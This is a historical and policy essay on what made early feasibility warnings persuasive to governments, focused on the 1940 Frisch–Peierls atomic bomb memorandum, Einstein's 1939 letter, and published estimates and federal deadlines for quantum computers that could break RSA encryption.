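# What Made Early Feasibility Warnings About Unprecedented Technologies Persuasive to Governments

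## What a feasibility warning is and how government responses can be compared

A feasibility warning is a claim to a government that an unprecedented capability is achievable or soon will be. Physicists made such claims about the atomic bomb from the 1930s on, engineers made them about radar and the jet engine, and since 2023 companies and government testers have made them about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Governments have responded very differently to these claims. The British Air Ministry found money for radar within weeks in 1935 but left the inventor of the jet engine to look for private backers. In 1951 Argentina's president wrongly announced that his country had mastered controlled nuclear fusion.

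These episodes differ a great deal, but they share several parts. A messenger delivers the warning but need not have written it. Albert Einstein, for example, signed a letter that another physicist, Leo Szilard, had largely drafted. A receiving institution, such as an office or committee, judges the warning and can pass it on, fund work on it or shelve it. The warning usually comes with an ask, for money, priority or restraint. Some warnings contain an estimate, such as a weight, a cost or a date, which an official can compare with a threshold, the value at which the decision changes. A messenger may also be able to offer a demonstration, a test staged so that officials or their observers see the effect themselves. The closest equivalent in AI is a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, often in a dangerous field such as hacking. The British government's AI Security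 Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, runs many of these.

### Forecasts, intelligence and sales pitches

A feasibility warning most closely resembles a forecast of harm. When epidemiologists warned European governments about the coronavirus in early 2020, no minister doubted that a virus could cause a pandemic. The dispute was over how bad this one would be, and the political scientist Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, suggests that officials may have underestimated it because their plans assumed influenza. A feasibility warning must first persuade its audience that something is possible, when they have no past instance to reason from, not even a misleading one. It also doesn't have to be about harm. Radar was good news for British officials, and the "warning" in such a case is mostly that another country may develop the technology too.

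An intelligence report concerns what a particular adversary has or intends, which a photograph or a well-placed agent can settle. Whether a feasibility warning is right depends on nature and engineering, which are the same in every country. The two can overlap, as in 1943, when British officials had agents' reports and photographs of a large German rocket, but some of their scientific advisers discounted this evidence because they thought such a rocket impossible.

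The inventor's sales pitch is harder to separate. Warnings reach decision-makers from all sides, typically with a request for more spending attached, and officials learn to look for the interest behind the claim, as Meyer observes. But an interest proves little. Szilard held a patent on the nuclear chain reaction and Frank Whittle held one on the jet engine, and the AI developers who tell governments what their models can do also sell those models. A more workable test is whether the government can check the claim before it pays. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, the authors of the 1940 memorandum on the atomic bomb, set out their reasoning on a few typed pages that any competent physicist could go through. Harry Grindell Matthews, who offered the British government a death ray in 1924, would not explain how it worked. (The test is imperfect, because real inventors keep secrets as well.)

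A prediction addressed to nobody in particular does not count as a feasibility warning. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists the novel as a possible early effort against nuclear danger. Wells may well have meant it as one, but he did not address it to any institution or request any action, so there is no government response to measure.

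### The cases and the science behind them

| Date | Warning | Receiving government |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, proposes a jet engine for aircraft | Britain |
| 1934–36 | Leo Szilard patents the nuclear chain reaction and offers the patent to the armed services | Britain |
| 1935 | Robert Watson-Watt, a radio researcher, proposes detecting aircraft by radio | Britain |
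| 1939 | Einstein's letter tells President Roosevelt that uranium may make a new kind of bomb possible | United States |
| 1940 | Frisch and Peierls estimate that an atomic bomb could be small enough for an aircraft | Britain |
| 1942 | Werner Heisenberg and other physicists brief the armaments minister, Albert Speer, on nuclear research | Germany |
| 1943 | Intelligence officers report a German long-range rocket, later known as the V-2 | Britain |
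| 1945 | Scientists on the bomb project, in the Franck Report, argue against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan | United States |
| 1948–51 | Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist, persuades President Juan Perón that he can control fusion | Argentina |
| 1994 onward | Peter Shor, a mathematician, shows that a large quantum computer would break widely used encryption | United States and others |
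| 2023–26 | AI developers and AISI report dangerous capabilities in frontier AI models | Britain, United States and others |

Half of these cases involve a little nuclear physics. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron, a particle without electric charge, can split the nucleus of a uranium atom. Physicists named the process fission. Each split releases a few new neutrons and millions of times more energy per atom than a chemical explosion does. If those neutrons split more nuclei, they start a chain reaction.

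Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, which does not sustain a chain reaction by itself. Fewer than one atom in a hundred is the lighter form, uranium-235, which splits readily. The two are chemically almost identical, so separating them is slow and very expensive. The lump of uranium must also be large enough, because a small one loses too many neutrons through its surface. The critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Physicists had this idea well before they had a trustworthy number for it. Officials needed the number because a critical mass of many tonnes would have meant a bomb that only a ship could carry.

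Radar uses radio echoes, which work much like the echo of a shout off a cliff. A transmitter sends out a short burst of radio waves, an aircraft reflects a tiny part of them, and a receiver times the return. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so a delay of one thousandth of a second means the aircraft is about 150 kilometres away. In 1935 it was still unclear whether the echo would be strong enough to detect.

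A gas turbine draws in air, compresses it and burns fuel in it. The hot gas spins a bladed wheel, the turbine, which drives the compressor. In a jet engine, the energy left over throws the gas out of the back and pushes the aircraft forward. The inefficient compressors of the 1920s left hardly any energy for this. Running the engine hotter would have helped, but the available metals could not stand the heat for long. An expert who correctly said that existing gas turbines were useless for flight could therefore still be wrong about the next one.

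### Belief, study and commitment

*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) describes warnings as a mixture of claims about knowledge, relevance and action. For an atomic bomb, these would be that it can work, that it matters in this war, and that the government should pay for it now. An official can accept that the bomb can work and still refuse to pay for it. *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, also by Meyer, De Franco and Otto, treats being noticed, being believed and being acted upon as separate results. Some experts aim only for the first two. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised on the coronavirus, was satisfied to be "heard and understood", according to Meyer.

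The most important distinction for feasibility warnings is between a government believing a claim, paying for a study of it, and committing to it, which means giving it substantial money, staff or legal force. Popular accounts often merge these responses. For example, Einstein's letter is often credited with launching the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, but he signed it in August 1939, three years before the US Army set up the project in August 1942.

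The steps need not come in order, either. An official who gives a bomb a one-in-ten chance of working may still commit if the enemy might build it first, and one who fully believes a warning may do nothing because the request is too large. A study is the most ambiguous response, since it can lead to a commitment or be a polite way to drop the matter. Recording a response only as "accepted" can also mislead, as Szilard's patent shows. AI Impacts records that the War Office refused the patent and that the Admiralty took it in February 1936, after a supporting letter from the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann. The Admiralty agreed to keep the patent secret but did not start a research programme.

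The time between these steps, counted from the day the warning arrives, is the best available measure of persuasion. A yes-or-no measure is too coarse, because a technology that works eventually convinces everyone. It would count Whittle as having persuaded the Air Ministry, because the Royal Air Force was flying jets by 1944. But the ministry waited about ten years before ordering an engine, which suggests that his proposal did little to persuade officials compared with the running engine. Dates are also better documented than opinions. They appear in letters, minutes and budgets, while historians have to infer what officials believed from statements often made long afterwards.

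Responses are easier to compare if the time a government takes to start examining a warning is separated from the time it then takes to approve a programme. Britain had a committee at work within weeks of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum of March 1940 and authorised Tube Alloys, its bomb programme, in August 1941, seventeen months after the memorandum. The first delay probably reflects who delivered the warning and how plausible the claim was. The second has more to do with cost and later evidence.

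The time a government took to respond is an imperfect measure of how persuasive a warning was. War shortens it, and so does an inexpensive request like Szilard's. A warning can also be delayed before it reaches officials, as when Einstein's letter took more than two months to reach Roosevelt. Nor does a fast response show good judgment, since Perón's government began building Richter a laboratory within about a year of hearing his false claim. Response times are comparable only between warnings that asked for similar things in similar circumstances, and there are few such pairs.

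### Two tools from scholarship

Research on environmental policy offers one explanation of why only some advice influences officials. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, international crop research and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that information affects decisions only if its audience finds it sufficiently credible, salient and legitimate. Information is credible if it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. It is salient if it is relevant to a choice the audience faces and comes neither too early nor too late. It is legitimate if the process behind it seems unbiased and fair. Because these judgments depend on the audience, the same document can meet all three criteria in one office but not in another.

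Cash and colleagues argue that strength in one of the three qualities does not make up for weakness in another, and that advice fails if any of them falls below some minimum. They cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the biodiversity treaty largely ignored because it addressed questions that held little interest for them. Fixing one weakness can also create another. For example, bringing officials into the research makes it more relevant to them but invites suspicion that politics shaped the findings. The group's later journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), recommends institutions that translate and mediate between scientists and decision-makers and so raise all three qualities together. It draws on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a work on how scientists communicate the danger of eruptions.

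The framework's cases are mostly public exchanges that went on for years among many parties, so it fits secret or wartime warnings less well. Credibility still applies, especially the observation that people who cannot judge the science look instead at who took part and what the organisation got right before. Salience also applies, as with the chain-reaction patent that Szilard filed in 1934, in peacetime and before anyone had discovered fission. Legitimacy probably mattered less when a single ministry decided in secret, but it may matter more with AI, where much of the evidence comes from companies whose products are at stake. The framework also risks circularity, because after any warning fails, one can name a quality it must have lacked. It is therefore informative only where papers from the time record what officials actually objected to.

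Cash and colleagues mostly leave out the competition for an official's attention. Roberta Wohlstetter, an American strategist, made it the centre of *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of why the United States failed to foresee Japan's attack of December 1941. A signal is a piece of evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is the irrelevant or contradictory material around it. The signals included decoded Japanese cables and ship movements, according to the Los Angeles Times obituary *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. Wohlstetter argued that the relevant materials were available but that the trouble was "a plethora of irrelevant ones", a phrase Zarate and Sokolski (2009) quote from the book in *Nuclear Heuristics*. She also found that signals that later seemed unmistakable had been ambiguous in 1941, and that some had been inconsistent with an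 attack on Hawaii.

Officials have to distinguish a feasibility warning from the other proposals they receive. Most claims to have invented something revolutionary are wrong, so an official who rejected all of them would usually be right but would still miss the warning that mattered. Showing that a rejected warning was correct is therefore not enough to fault the refusal. The fair test is whether anything available at the time set that warning apart from the other proposals.

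### Limits of the comparison

There are few usable cases. AI Impacts searched for past attempts to avert a novel danger that was at least fifteen years away and that leading scientists did not yet take seriously. Its page discusses four candidates, all concerning nuclear weapons. Szilard was involved in three of them, so the four are not fully independent.

Choosing famous cases distorts the sample further. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, retested three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to their outcome, and each time the conclusions changed. A list made up only of successes, such as the bomb and radar, would have the same flaw. Even if every successful messenger had an eminent patron, this would prove nothing without knowing how many unsuccessful ones had patrons too. Including refusals such as Whittle's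 and false claims such as Richter's reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, treats the proper frame of comparison as crucial to judging bias. Here that frame would be all the feasibility warnings that governments ever received. Nobody has a list of these, and the true warnings that officials threw away and no later event vindicated have left almost no trace.

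Possible causes also occur together, and finding the decisive one by comparing a handful of cases requires strong assumptions. Lieberson's *Small N's and big conclusions* lists them: one cause, no interactions between causes, no measurement errors and no role for chance. The case of the atomic bomb violates most of these assumptions. Compared with the United States in 1940, Britain had a better estimate, a differently composed committee and a war already under way, and further reading cannot isolate the effect of any one of these differences. Cases can still count against a theory, since one warning that succeeded without a demonstration shows that demonstrations are not necessary.

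Hindsight is another difficulty. Watson-Watt and Whittle both published memoirs after events had proved them right, and much of the colourful detail about obstructive officials comes from such books. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of past events with several possible outcomes, and found that those who were told how things had turned out rated that outcome as having been more likely all along. Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced this research. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of the experiment, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, and two failures, the later by Seda and colleagues in 2025.

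However, the historical problem does not depend on the size of the laboratory effect. A memoirist knows which meeting mattered and has reasons to remember it favorably. A committee minute from 1940 is better evidence of what persuaded the committee than anything its members wrote after Hiroshima, because the minute-taker did not yet know whether the bomb would work.

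## Numerical estimates: the atomic bomb memorandum of 1940 and the quantum threat to encryption

By the winter of 1939, experts had advised British ministers that an atomic bomb was no immediate danger. In August, Winston Churchill, still out of office, had passed on some of this advice in a letter to the air minister, Kingsley Wood, based on what Lindemann had told him. Churchill later printed the letter in his war memoirs. He feared that Germany would try to frighten Britain with talk of a secret uranium explosive, and he gave Wood reasons to ignore it. He wrote that only a minor constituent of uranium would work, that extracting it would take many years, that Germany had little uranium, and that any explosion would probably be little worse than one from existing explosives.

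Four months later Edward Appleton, who ran the government's research department, asked James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, for an opinion. According to Margaret Gowing's official history, *Britain and Atomic Energy* (1964), Chadwick replied that an explosion was probably possible but that the data were too poor to be sure. He estimated that it would need anything from one ton of uranium to thirty or forty. Lord Hankey, a minister in the War Cabinet, concluded from this that "we may sleep fairly comfortably in our beds".

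Hankey's reading was optimistic. He seems to have noticed the large numbers and overlooked the uncertainty. A range that wide mostly reflects ignorance, and its lower end was not reassuring, since the heaviest British bombers of the day could lift about three tons.

Most of the figures in tons also assumed ordinary uranium, which a minister could easily have missed. Hardly anyone had asked about a lump of pure uranium-235, because nobody knew how to make one. Peierls had published a general method for calculating critical mass in the autumn of 1939 but put no numbers into it. The necessary measurements were too rough, according to Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Around February 1940, Frisch asked him what would happen with a large sample of pure uranium-235. They made rough guesses at the missing quantities and calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams.

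### What the memorandum told an official

Frisch and Peierls wrote up the result in two parts. Reed describes a three-page summary in plain language and a seven-page technical appendix. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, a history of Britain's part in the bomb, counts six pages in all and puts the technical part first. The plain-language part begins by referring to "the attached detailed report", so Frisch and Peierls probably meant it as a covering document for an official to read before deciding whether to send the rest to a physicist.

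The memorandum gives its numbers in units that an air official used every day. The extracts in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Seeing a Super-Bomb* (2013) put the energy of the explosion at 1,000 tons of dynamite and the critical size at "about one pound". The blast would probably cover the centre of a big city. Reed points out that a typical bomb of the Second World War weighed 500 pounds with its casing. A reader who knew no physics could see that this was a different kind of weapon and that its essential ingredient would fit in a coat pocket.

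The technical part of the memorandum was for the people the official would consult. It covers why the bomb needed uranium-235, how Frisch and Peierls had estimated the critical mass, how much energy a bomb of a given size would release, and how a plant might separate the material. Lee thought a politician with a lay interest in science could understand even this part, unlike the "rather indigestible" papers that reached Roosevelt with Einstein's letter. Because the memorandum included both parts, the official didn't have to take the summary on trust.

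Frisch and Peierls were also careful to state how sure they were. Near the end of the memorandum's plain-language part, which the website Atomic Archive reprints as *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they conceded that they had no direct experiments to go on, "since nobody has ever yet built a super-bomb". They considered most of the underlying physics safely established and singled out only the critical size as uncertain. They were "fairly confident" of their estimate of about a pound, which proved badly wrong, but they acknowledged that it rested on unconfirmed theoretical ideas and that a much larger value would make the bomb harder to build.

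Frisch and Peierls added that separating a small amount of uranium would settle whether their estimate was right, and they urged the government to do at least that immediately. Even an official who doubted the estimate could agree to this modest request, because its purpose was to check the estimate. They also wanted production to start as soon as possible, but officials could approve the test without agreeing to that.

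The memorandum urged haste because all the theoretical data were in print, making it "quite conceivable" that German scientists were already working on the bomb. No shelter would protect a population against it, and the best reply would be the threat of a similar bomb. Separating enough uranium would take months even if everything went well, so a government that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late. If nobody in Germany had thought of the idea, it was vital that no rumour of the memorandum got out. Officials therefore had a reason to act in either case, and keeping the memorandum secret required little effort.

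Frisch and Peierls wrote that they did not feel competent to discuss the bomb's strategic value, but they did call it "practically irresistible". They also warned that wind would spread the radioactive material and that the bomb could probably not be used without killing large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". Someone trying only to sell the project would have left this drawback out, so including it probably helped their credibility, although no document shows an official reacting to it. It also didn't weaken the case for building the bomb, since they had argued for possessing one as a deterrent even if Britain never meant to attack with it.

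### From Birmingham to Tizard

Frisch and Peierls could not take the memorandum to a minister themselves because they were refugees from Nazi rule who, under British law, were enemy aliens or had only just ceased to be. The same status had kept Frisch out of secret radar work, which is partly why he had time to think about uranium. They gave the memorandum to Mark Oliphant, the Australian physicist who headed their department at Birmingham. In March, Oliphant forwarded it to Henry Tizard, the chemist who chaired the government's main scientific committee on air warfare. Oliphant wrote in his covering letter that the matter deserved to be taken seriously, if only to make sure that the Germans were not making such a bomb.

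Tizard had good reason to take Oliphant's letter seriously. Only weeks earlier, two physicists in Oliphant's laboratory had built the cavity magnetron, a generator of short radio waves that greatly improved radar. A letter from two foreign theorists would not have carried the same weight, so the estimate's influence cannot be separated from that of Oliphant's endorsement.

Tizard was not convinced. According to Lee, he told the War Cabinet that the probability of "anything of real military significance" was very low. He nevertheless asked George Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College London, to convene what became known as the MAUD Committee. It first met on 10 April 1940 (Ptak, 2008). According to Reed, Frisch and Peierls could not join because they were refugees, but Thomson arranged for them to serve as consultants.

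Tizard thought the bomb improbable, but he had the memorandum examined, partly because it gave him a specific question to decide. When the question was whether uranium might have some military use, Chadwick answered that it might and that more research would help. The memorandum let Tizard ask whether the critical mass was nearer a pound or a ton, which half a dozen physicists could work on, and he committed himself to very little by asking them.

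### Why kilograms mattered

The estimate bore on two thresholds, one of which was the weight an aircraft could lift. According to the Churchill Archives Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*, Einstein thought in 1939 that a uranium bomb would probably have to travel by ship. A bomb that has to be sailed into a harbour is of limited use against an enemy with a navy and coastal guns. A few kilograms of explosive material would leave nearly all of a bomber's load for the rest of the weapon.

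The other threshold was the quantity of uranium-235 that a country could separate in wartime. Lee describes the earlier view that separating large quantities would be prohibitively expensive and take "the efforts of an entire nation", which seemed inconceivable. When Frisch and Peierls wrote, nobody had isolated a single gram. Reducing the requirement from several tons to about a pound turned an absurd project into a very difficult one. Peierls later recalled them telling each other that a separation plant would be worth having even if it cost as much as a battleship. The remark sounds like a story polished by retelling, but it shows how the lower estimate made the plant comparable to something governments already bought.

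Accounts of the memorandum differ slightly on the figure. The memorandum's plain-language part gives "about one pound", or some 450 grams, while Reed gives 600 grams and Lee gives approximately one kilogram. These differences would not have mattered to Tizard, since each value was roughly a thousand times smaller than Chadwick's lowest estimate.

### Whether a correct figure would have persuaded

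All of these figures were far too low. Reed puts the modern value at about 46 kilograms and traces the mistake to one input, Frisch and Peierls's overestimate of how readily uranium-235 splits. He does not think this discredits the memorandum, which in his view touched on every key aspect of the physics, strategy and ethics of nuclear warfare. He also notes that their estimate of the bomb's power, equivalent to 1,000 tons of dynamite, was "ultimately very conservative".

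Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, calls the estimate a "gross underestimate" but argues that the value Frisch and Peierls chose for the unmeasured quantity was not unreasonable at the time. If Pearson is right, more care would not have produced the correct figure in March 1940. The realistic alternative was a wide range that contained it. Several governments received a range like that within two years, so there is some evidence of how they responded.

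The table combines the 1939 advice and the memorandum with later figures. The figures for 1941 come from *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021), and the German figure comes from *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016).

| Date | Source of the figure | Amount needed | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1939 | Chadwick, for Britain | 1 to 30 or 40 tons, mostly on the assumption of ordinary uranium | Nothing |
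| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls, for Britain | About 0.6 kg | Set up a committee within weeks |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD Committee, for Britain | 9 kg ("most likely") to 43 kg ("pessimistic") | Authorised a bomb programme in August 1941 |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences committee, for the United States | 2 to 100 kg | Moved to a full-scale programme during 1942 |
| Spring 1942 | Anonymous report to German Army Ordnance | 10 to 100 kg | Did not start a full-scale bomb programme |

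Britain committed to the bomb after its own committee had raised the memorandum's 600-gram estimate of the critical mass at least fifteenfold. British and American scientists had realised soon after March 1940 that the original figure was probably much too low. The American estimate covered a wider range, in which the highest value was fifty times the lowest, but the United States also committed. Every value in that range was light enough for an aircraft to carry. Officials can act on a very imprecise estimate if the whole range lies on the same side of the threshold that matters to their decision.

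The error could have mattered for isotope separation. The true figure, 46 kilograms of uranium-235, was more than seventy times what the memorandum implied, and would have required a much larger plant or a much longer wait. By 1941 the governments had a year of research to weigh against the higher figure, which Tizard did not have in March 1940. Still, he was deciding only whether to convene some physicists, and 46 kilograms would have startled anyone who had been hearing about tons. A correct figure would probably have led to the same committee, perhaps a little more slowly.

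The mistake may have done more to persuade Frisch and Peierls to write the memorandum than to persuade the government. According to Reed, the small result alarmed them, and they felt a duty to inform the government because German scientists might be thinking along the same lines. If their guesses had given them 46 kilograms of a substance that nobody had ever separated, they might have felt less urgency and never written the memorandum.

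Germany does not fit the pattern in the table. The German army's estimated range contained the true value and closely resembled the American one, but the state did not back a bomb, mainly because of money, time and the course of the war. The case shows that a sound estimate below the aircraft threshold does not produce a commitment by itself.

### Estimates of a code-breaking quantum computer

The memorandum is a single case, and it was secret, so nobody could watch officials respond to a series of changing estimates. Outsiders can see how officials respond to the quantum threat to encryption, because researchers have for years published estimates of the quantum computer needed to break it, and governments have published deadlines for replacing vulnerable systems.

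RSA, one of the most widely used forms of encryption, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. The common version, RSA-2048, uses a product 617 digits long. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find the primes efficiently. Quantum computers use qubits, which, unlike ordinary bits, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Errors occur constantly in qubits, so designers combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. The estimates that reach officials usually count physical qubits, which are the ones engineers have to build.

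In 2012, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 was about a billion. In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and the Swedish researcher Martin Ekerå lowered the estimate to 20 million, with the machine running for eight hours. In May 2025, Gidney lowered it to less than one million, with a running time of under a week. Both papers give the qubit estimate in the title, so a minister can learn the main result without reading the paper.

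Several lower estimates have appeared in quick succession in 2026. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) lists Pinnacle, a design from the company Iceberg Quantum with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, and a California Institute of Technology proposal to run Shor's algorithm on as few as 10,000 qubits made from single atoms. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, 2026) gave an estimate of about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days using "cat qubits", which are designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error. The calculation assumes that this kind of error never happens, and the requirement rises to about 45,000 qubits in a less favourable case.

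These figures describe different machines, so they don't show that a single design shrank two-thousandfold in seven years. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman, Gidney and colleagues, 2026) charts only estimates that make comparable assumptions about hardware, and leaves out papers that changed those assumptions more aggressively. It says that Pinnacle needs much more demanding connections between qubits, relies on error-correcting codes that researchers have not yet simulated extensively, and would take nearly a month to run. For elliptic-curve encryption, another widely used type, it considers a conventional design with half a million qubits better understood and probably easier to build than a Pinnacle-style machine with under 100,000.

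The number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 on the conventional design has hardly changed since May 2025. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (November 2026) still assumes a machine of one million qubits but shortens the running time from 3.10 days to 2.66. It also estimates that a different kind of hardware would need only 51,703 qubits, and describes all its figures as "resource estimates rather than hardware demonstrations". Researchers are also reducing the computation itself, sometimes with AI. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used a language model to search for more efficient circuits and cut the number of resource-intensive operations by between 25 and 43 per cent against a rival design of similar size.

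The estimated amount of uranium needed for a bomb fell from tons to a pound mostly because the 1940 memorandum assumed a pure isotope, which nobody could yet produce, instead of ordinary uranium. Similarly, the estimated number of qubits needed to break encryption fell from a million to tens of thousands mostly because newer estimates assume different types of hardware, which nobody has yet built at that scale. Changing the assumption can be legitimate, and in 1940 it was the memorandum's main contribution. But officials then have to judge the new assumption as well as the new number. Reassuring estimates are equally fragile, because a new method could overturn them.

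### Whether the deadlines followed the estimates

Post-quantum cryptography is encryption that runs on ordinary computers and is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Governments want organisations to switch to it before a quantum computer can break current encryption, and the dates show that they followed the published estimates closely.

| Date | Estimate for RSA-2048 | Government action |
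|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About a billion qubits | |
| 2015–16 | | The US National Security Agency (NSA) announces a future transition, and the standards institute NIST invites new algorithms |
| 2019 | 20 million | |
| 2022 | | A US national security memorandum sets a target of 2035 |
| 2024 | | NIST publishes its first post-quantum standards |
| March 2025 | | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sets milestones for 2028, 2031 and 2035 |
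| May 2025 | Under 1 million | |
| February–March 2026 | Under 100,000, then about 10,000, on newer hardware designs | |
| June 2026 | | A US executive order sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 |

Policy began to move before the estimates fell. The NSA and NIST started when the best-known estimate was still around a billion qubits, far more than engineers could build. The United States set its 2035 target three years after the estimate fell to 20 million. Britain published its timetable two months before the estimate fell to under a million, so Gidney's second paper cannot have prompted it.

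Officials had good reason not to wait, because an adversary can copy encrypted messages today and read them once a suitable quantum computer exists, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for x years, the switch to new encryption takes y years, and the machine arrives in z years, then some secrets will leak if x + y is greater than z. In 2022 the American government gave itself thirteen years for the switch. A message sent under the old encryption in 2035 and needing ten years of secrecy would be safe only if no machine appeared before 2045. Hardly anyone could promise that in 2022, whether breaking the encryption would take 20 million qubits or a billion.

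In 1940, the critical mass could be compared directly with the known load of an aircraft. Officials have no such fixed threshold for qubits. For the inequality they need z, a date, and to get from 20 million qubits to a date they must also predict how fast hardware will improve, which is a second and much less certain forecast.

The 2026 order is the best candidate for a decision that followed the estimates. President Trump signed it on 22 June, three months after the figure of 10,000 appeared. It requires federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods for key exchange by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. The Hacker News (2026) calculates that these deadlines are four to five years earlier than the government's previous timetable. The order counts as a commitment because it has legal force and extends to contractors, but it provides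 no money and depends on what Congress appropriates.

The text of the order (Federal Register, 2026) contains no qubit figure. Its stated reasons are that large quantum computers will threaten encryption and that adversaries may already be collecting data, both of which were equally true in 2022. A White House fact sheet, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, came closer to explaining the new dates by recognising "the reality of the accelerating quantum industry". *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, by the law firm Wiley, also lists an accelerating timeline for large quantum computers among the things that prompted the order.

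This suggests that the estimates mattered indirectly. Companies used them, together with news of better hardware, to set dates. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Microsoft and others warned that a code-breaking machine could appear within about five years, and Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare set themselves a deadline of 2029. An official can compare "within five years" with "2035" without knowing what a qubit is. It's also possible that the spring papers arrived too late to make much difference. Kelley (2026), in *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future*, described the order and its companion as "long-awaited", so officials had probably been drafting them before the lowest estimates came out. The May 2025 cut in the estimates was early enough to have influenced a draft, but no public document connects the two.

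A warning in the first days of December 2026 prompted government action without any estimate of this kind. Anthropic disclosed research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards that agencies are supposed to be adopting. The company saw no practical break but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Within days, the NSA issued an advisory telling operators of national security systems to move faster and to make sure they could replace any algorithm again later. The head of the NCSC also urged organisations with sensitive data to speed up, while recommending "a measured approach" for most users.

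The agencies acted impressively fast, but advice is easier to give than a commitment, and they were asking for something they already wanted. A rule requiring quantum-resistant algorithms in new national security purchases was due to take effect on 1 January, so an advisory in early December would have made sense even if Anthropic had published nothing.

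## The messenger: Einstein's letter and other appeals to heads of government

The American appeals of 1939 are more useful than the Frisch–Peierls memorandum for judging what a messenger contributes, because several people took much the same claim to the same government within eight months, and none had a usable figure for the size of a bomb.

### From the Navy to the White House

In March 1939, Szilard and a colleague at Columbia University found that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, which made a chain reaction a serious possibility. Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who had won the Nobel Prize a few months earlier, found the same thing at Columbia. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian-born physicist from Princeton, told them the matter was too serious to handle alone and they had to inform the government. George Pegram, who headed the physics department, telephoned the Navy Department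 and arranged for Fermi to meet its representatives. The Navy expressed interest and asked for news of further results, according to the official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), but nothing else came of the meeting.

Szilard's recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, suggest why Fermi's briefing made little impression on the Navy. Fermi described the possibilities "in his cautious way". He had earlier put the chance that uranium would emit neutrons at about ten per cent, and he thought the conservative course was to play the danger down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and prepare for it. Ross Gunn, a Navy adviser who attended, afterwards telephoned the physicist Merle Tuve to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. Fermi was probably the best-qualified person in the country to brief the Navy on neutrons, but his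 reputation among physicists evidently meant little to his audience.

In July, new calculations made Szilard more optimistic, and he asked Gunn whether the Navy could pay for faster experiments. Gunn replied that the Navy had almost no way to support such research but would like to hear of any results.

Einstein's letter began as a warning to Belgium. Szilard and Wigner feared that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, and Szilard remembered that Einstein knew the Belgian queen. They drove to his holiday cabin on Long Island, where Einstein first heard of a nuclear chain reaction and quickly saw what it implied. He agreed to write to a Belgian official he knew. Wigner wanted to give the State Department two weeks to object before they sent the letter.

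Szilard was uneasy about this plan and asked a fellow refugee, the economist Gustav Stolper, for advice. Stolper sent him to Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist who knew President Roosevelt. Sachs said that going to any government department would be useless, but that if Einstein wrote to Roosevelt, he would deliver the letter himself.

Szilard drafted a long and a short version of the letter because he did not know how much a president would read about uranium. Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August. Mad Sociologist Blog's *The Most Consequential Man You Never Heard Of* (2025) quotes the passage in which Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction now seemed almost certain in the immediate future, but that extremely powerful bombs were only "conceivable–though much less certain".

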